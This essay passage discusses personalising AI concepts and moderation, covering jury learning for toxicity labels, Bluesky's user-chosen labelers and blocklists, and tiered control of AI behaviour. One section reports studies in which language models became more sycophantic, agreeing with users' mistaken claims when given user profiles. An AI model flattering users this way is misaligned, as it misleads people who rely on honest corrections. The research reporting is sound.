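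People who corrected a robot's idea of a safe distance liked the results. But correcting a concept takes dozens of answers, and someone first has to notice that a correction is needed. Programs that look for missing concepts may not help Elena, because brevity explains many of her choices fairly well. Kirk and colleagues warn that marginalised communities may have to do more of this work because the defaults suit them less, and they call feedback a form of volunteer labour that benefits companies.

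Developers could give badly served people more influence during training. In the example with 100 raters, the program would have to multiply the influence of the five who share Elena's weights by about 15 before it retained faith as a component. Meta Reward Modeling's reweighting is much milder, and it barely helped the worst-served users. But multiplying influence by 15 may fit the program to people's mistakes, because inconsistent answers cause high losses just as unusual tastes do.

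### Jury learning

Jury learning keeps different people's definitions separate and requires someone to choose among them openly. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment for toxicity. A moderator fills twelve jury seats by specifying traits such as gender, race and political affiliation. The program picks annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 different juries of the same composition and takes the median.

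The method models individuals because people in a group disagree. It also accounts for how strongly jurors feel by averaging their ratings. In the study, a comment counted as toxic if its average rating was at least 1, or "slightly toxic". If four of the twelve jurors rate a comment 3 and the other eight rate it 0, the average is 1 and the comment counts as toxic, although a majority vote would have cleared it.

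Jury learning, which predicts each annotator's ratings individually, reduced the differences in accuracy between groups. A standard model's average error was 0.83 rating points for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. With jury learning, the errors were 0.62 and 0.65.

The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse the choices of 16 moderators. A jury matching the original dataset's annotators would be 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and changed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's decisions. Most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time on the comments whose decisions changed, compared with 37% on the rest.

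These results show that a jury's composition matters, but not which jury is right. A moderator could leave out the people a comment targets, or choose racist jurors and get a racist model. The program can't fill seats when the dataset has too few matching people, and the researchers had to drop about 4% of the juror profiles that moderators requested. Annotators must reveal traits such as race or sexual orientation, which someone might later recover from the data. A company could also blame the jury for decisions the company itself should defend.

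Jury learning still gives every user the same verdict, so it suits decisions that have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a forum removes a comment. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting people try other compositions. A user who disagrees with a verdict could then object to the choice of jurors, which users can't do when majority labels hide that choice in the training data.

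### Labels that people choose

On the social network Bluesky, people can choose whose labels to use. Bluesky (2024) announced that anyone could run a labeler, a moderation service that labels posts or accounts. Users subscribe to the labelers they want, and the labels can hide or blur posts. In the company's example, a "Spider Shield" hides photographs of spiders and blurs drawings of them. The announcement also shows an independent labeler, The Chiller, marking a post as "rude", a label that Bluesky's own moderation service also uses. Users can see which service applied the label, and therefore whose idea of rudeness it reflects.

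*Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent labelers had applied 34.5 million labels by April 2025, compared with 12.3 million from official labelers. These totals don't show how many people used the labels, because subscriptions to labelers aren't public.

Sokoto and colleagues could measure subscriptions to blocklists, a simpler tool that hides every account on a list. Only 2.5% of Bluesky's users subscribed to one. The 100 most popular lists, created by 79 people, accounted for 66% of subscribers. When a list's owner adds an account, every subscriber blocks it automatically, so one owner's mistake can affect many users. Subscriptions to labelers may be less concentrated, but the blocklist figures suggest that when people can choose, most keep the default and many of the rest rely on a few popular curators.

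The default therefore still matters a great deal. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, checked the labels that Bluesky applies for all its users. They agreed with 84% of 1,000 sampled labels, but in 1,000 random posts they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as Bluesky had labelled. They judged harm by their own standard, so some of the difference may reflect a broader idea of harm rather than posts that Bluesky overlooked.

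Independent labelers are also costly to run. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) notes that outside providers have to host their own infrastructure without a clear incentive, and that users' data reaches more parties. Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants* funded a few early services, including Aegis, which volunteers ran mainly for LGBTQIA+ and marginalised users. Subscribing to such a service could reveal something private, since Bluesky explains that subscriptions aren't public but can be inferred by the servers handling a user's requests.

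Additional labels also mainly help people who want stricter moderation. The official app has Bluesky's moderation built in, and users can only add other services to it. Someone who finds the default too lenient can subscribe to a stricter labeler. But if Bluesky takes down a post because it misreads a reclaimed slur, no subscription will restore it. The author would have to persuade Bluesky to reverse the decision, or move with their readers to another app.

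### The case for common concepts

Shared concepts save people a lot of teaching, and they often work well. In tests by Eldagla and colleagues, personal deviations added nothing measurable to the population direction. Replacing every shared concept with personal ones would probably serve most users worse, at least until those users had supplied much more data.

Communities also need common concepts to enforce rules. Members of a forum can each hide the posts they consider harassment, but the forum can't ban someone for only some members. With a published definition, people also know in advance what they may post.

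Common concepts can also protect third parties. Suppose Ben's robot carries his coffee past Ana's laptop. With Ben's weights, it is more likely to take the short route close to the laptop, which saves him a little time but exposes Ana to the risk of a spill. It would be sensible for any robot near Ana's laptop to use her concept and weight. Kirk and colleagues refer to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would allow personalisation as long as it doesn't harm others.

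An assistant that adapts to a user may tell them what they want to hear, even when nobody else is involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for invented users, many of which contained claims that needed correcting. Placing a matching user profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different invented user also raised the rate, so adapting to the right person does not fully explain the increase. An unrelated long text slightly lowered the rate.

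*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links saved profiles to more agreement, though Llama 4 Scout was an exception. The paper argues that an assistant can personalise its responses without mirroring the user. In a political discussion, for example, it can recognise the user's view and still introduce others. Neither study tested personal weights on shared components, so the size of the effect may be different there. Shared concepts don't rule out flattery, since a common rubric for supportiveness can reward it for everyone.

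Personalisation also requires personal data, and grouping people with similar users can put them in categories they never agreed to. Some people could use personal definitions to excuse harm. If a user can decide what counts as misogynistic, he can have the assistant write abuse, then post it where others will see it.

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control. The law forbids some uses for everyone, such as generating child abuse material or inciting genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits on contested matters, such as whether its model may take a far-left or far-right position. Users control the rest, including style and reading level, but can't override the law or the company's limits. Under this scheme, Ben could redefine condescension for the replies he reads, but not harassment for the messages he sends to Ana.

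This division is sensible, but it doesn't settle what the common concepts mean. A company that forbids hateful content still has to decide when offensive content counts as hateful. If it uses the majority label of three crowdworkers, it will impose one group's threshold on everyone, as in HateXplain. Jury learning would at least make the choice of group visible and open to challenge.
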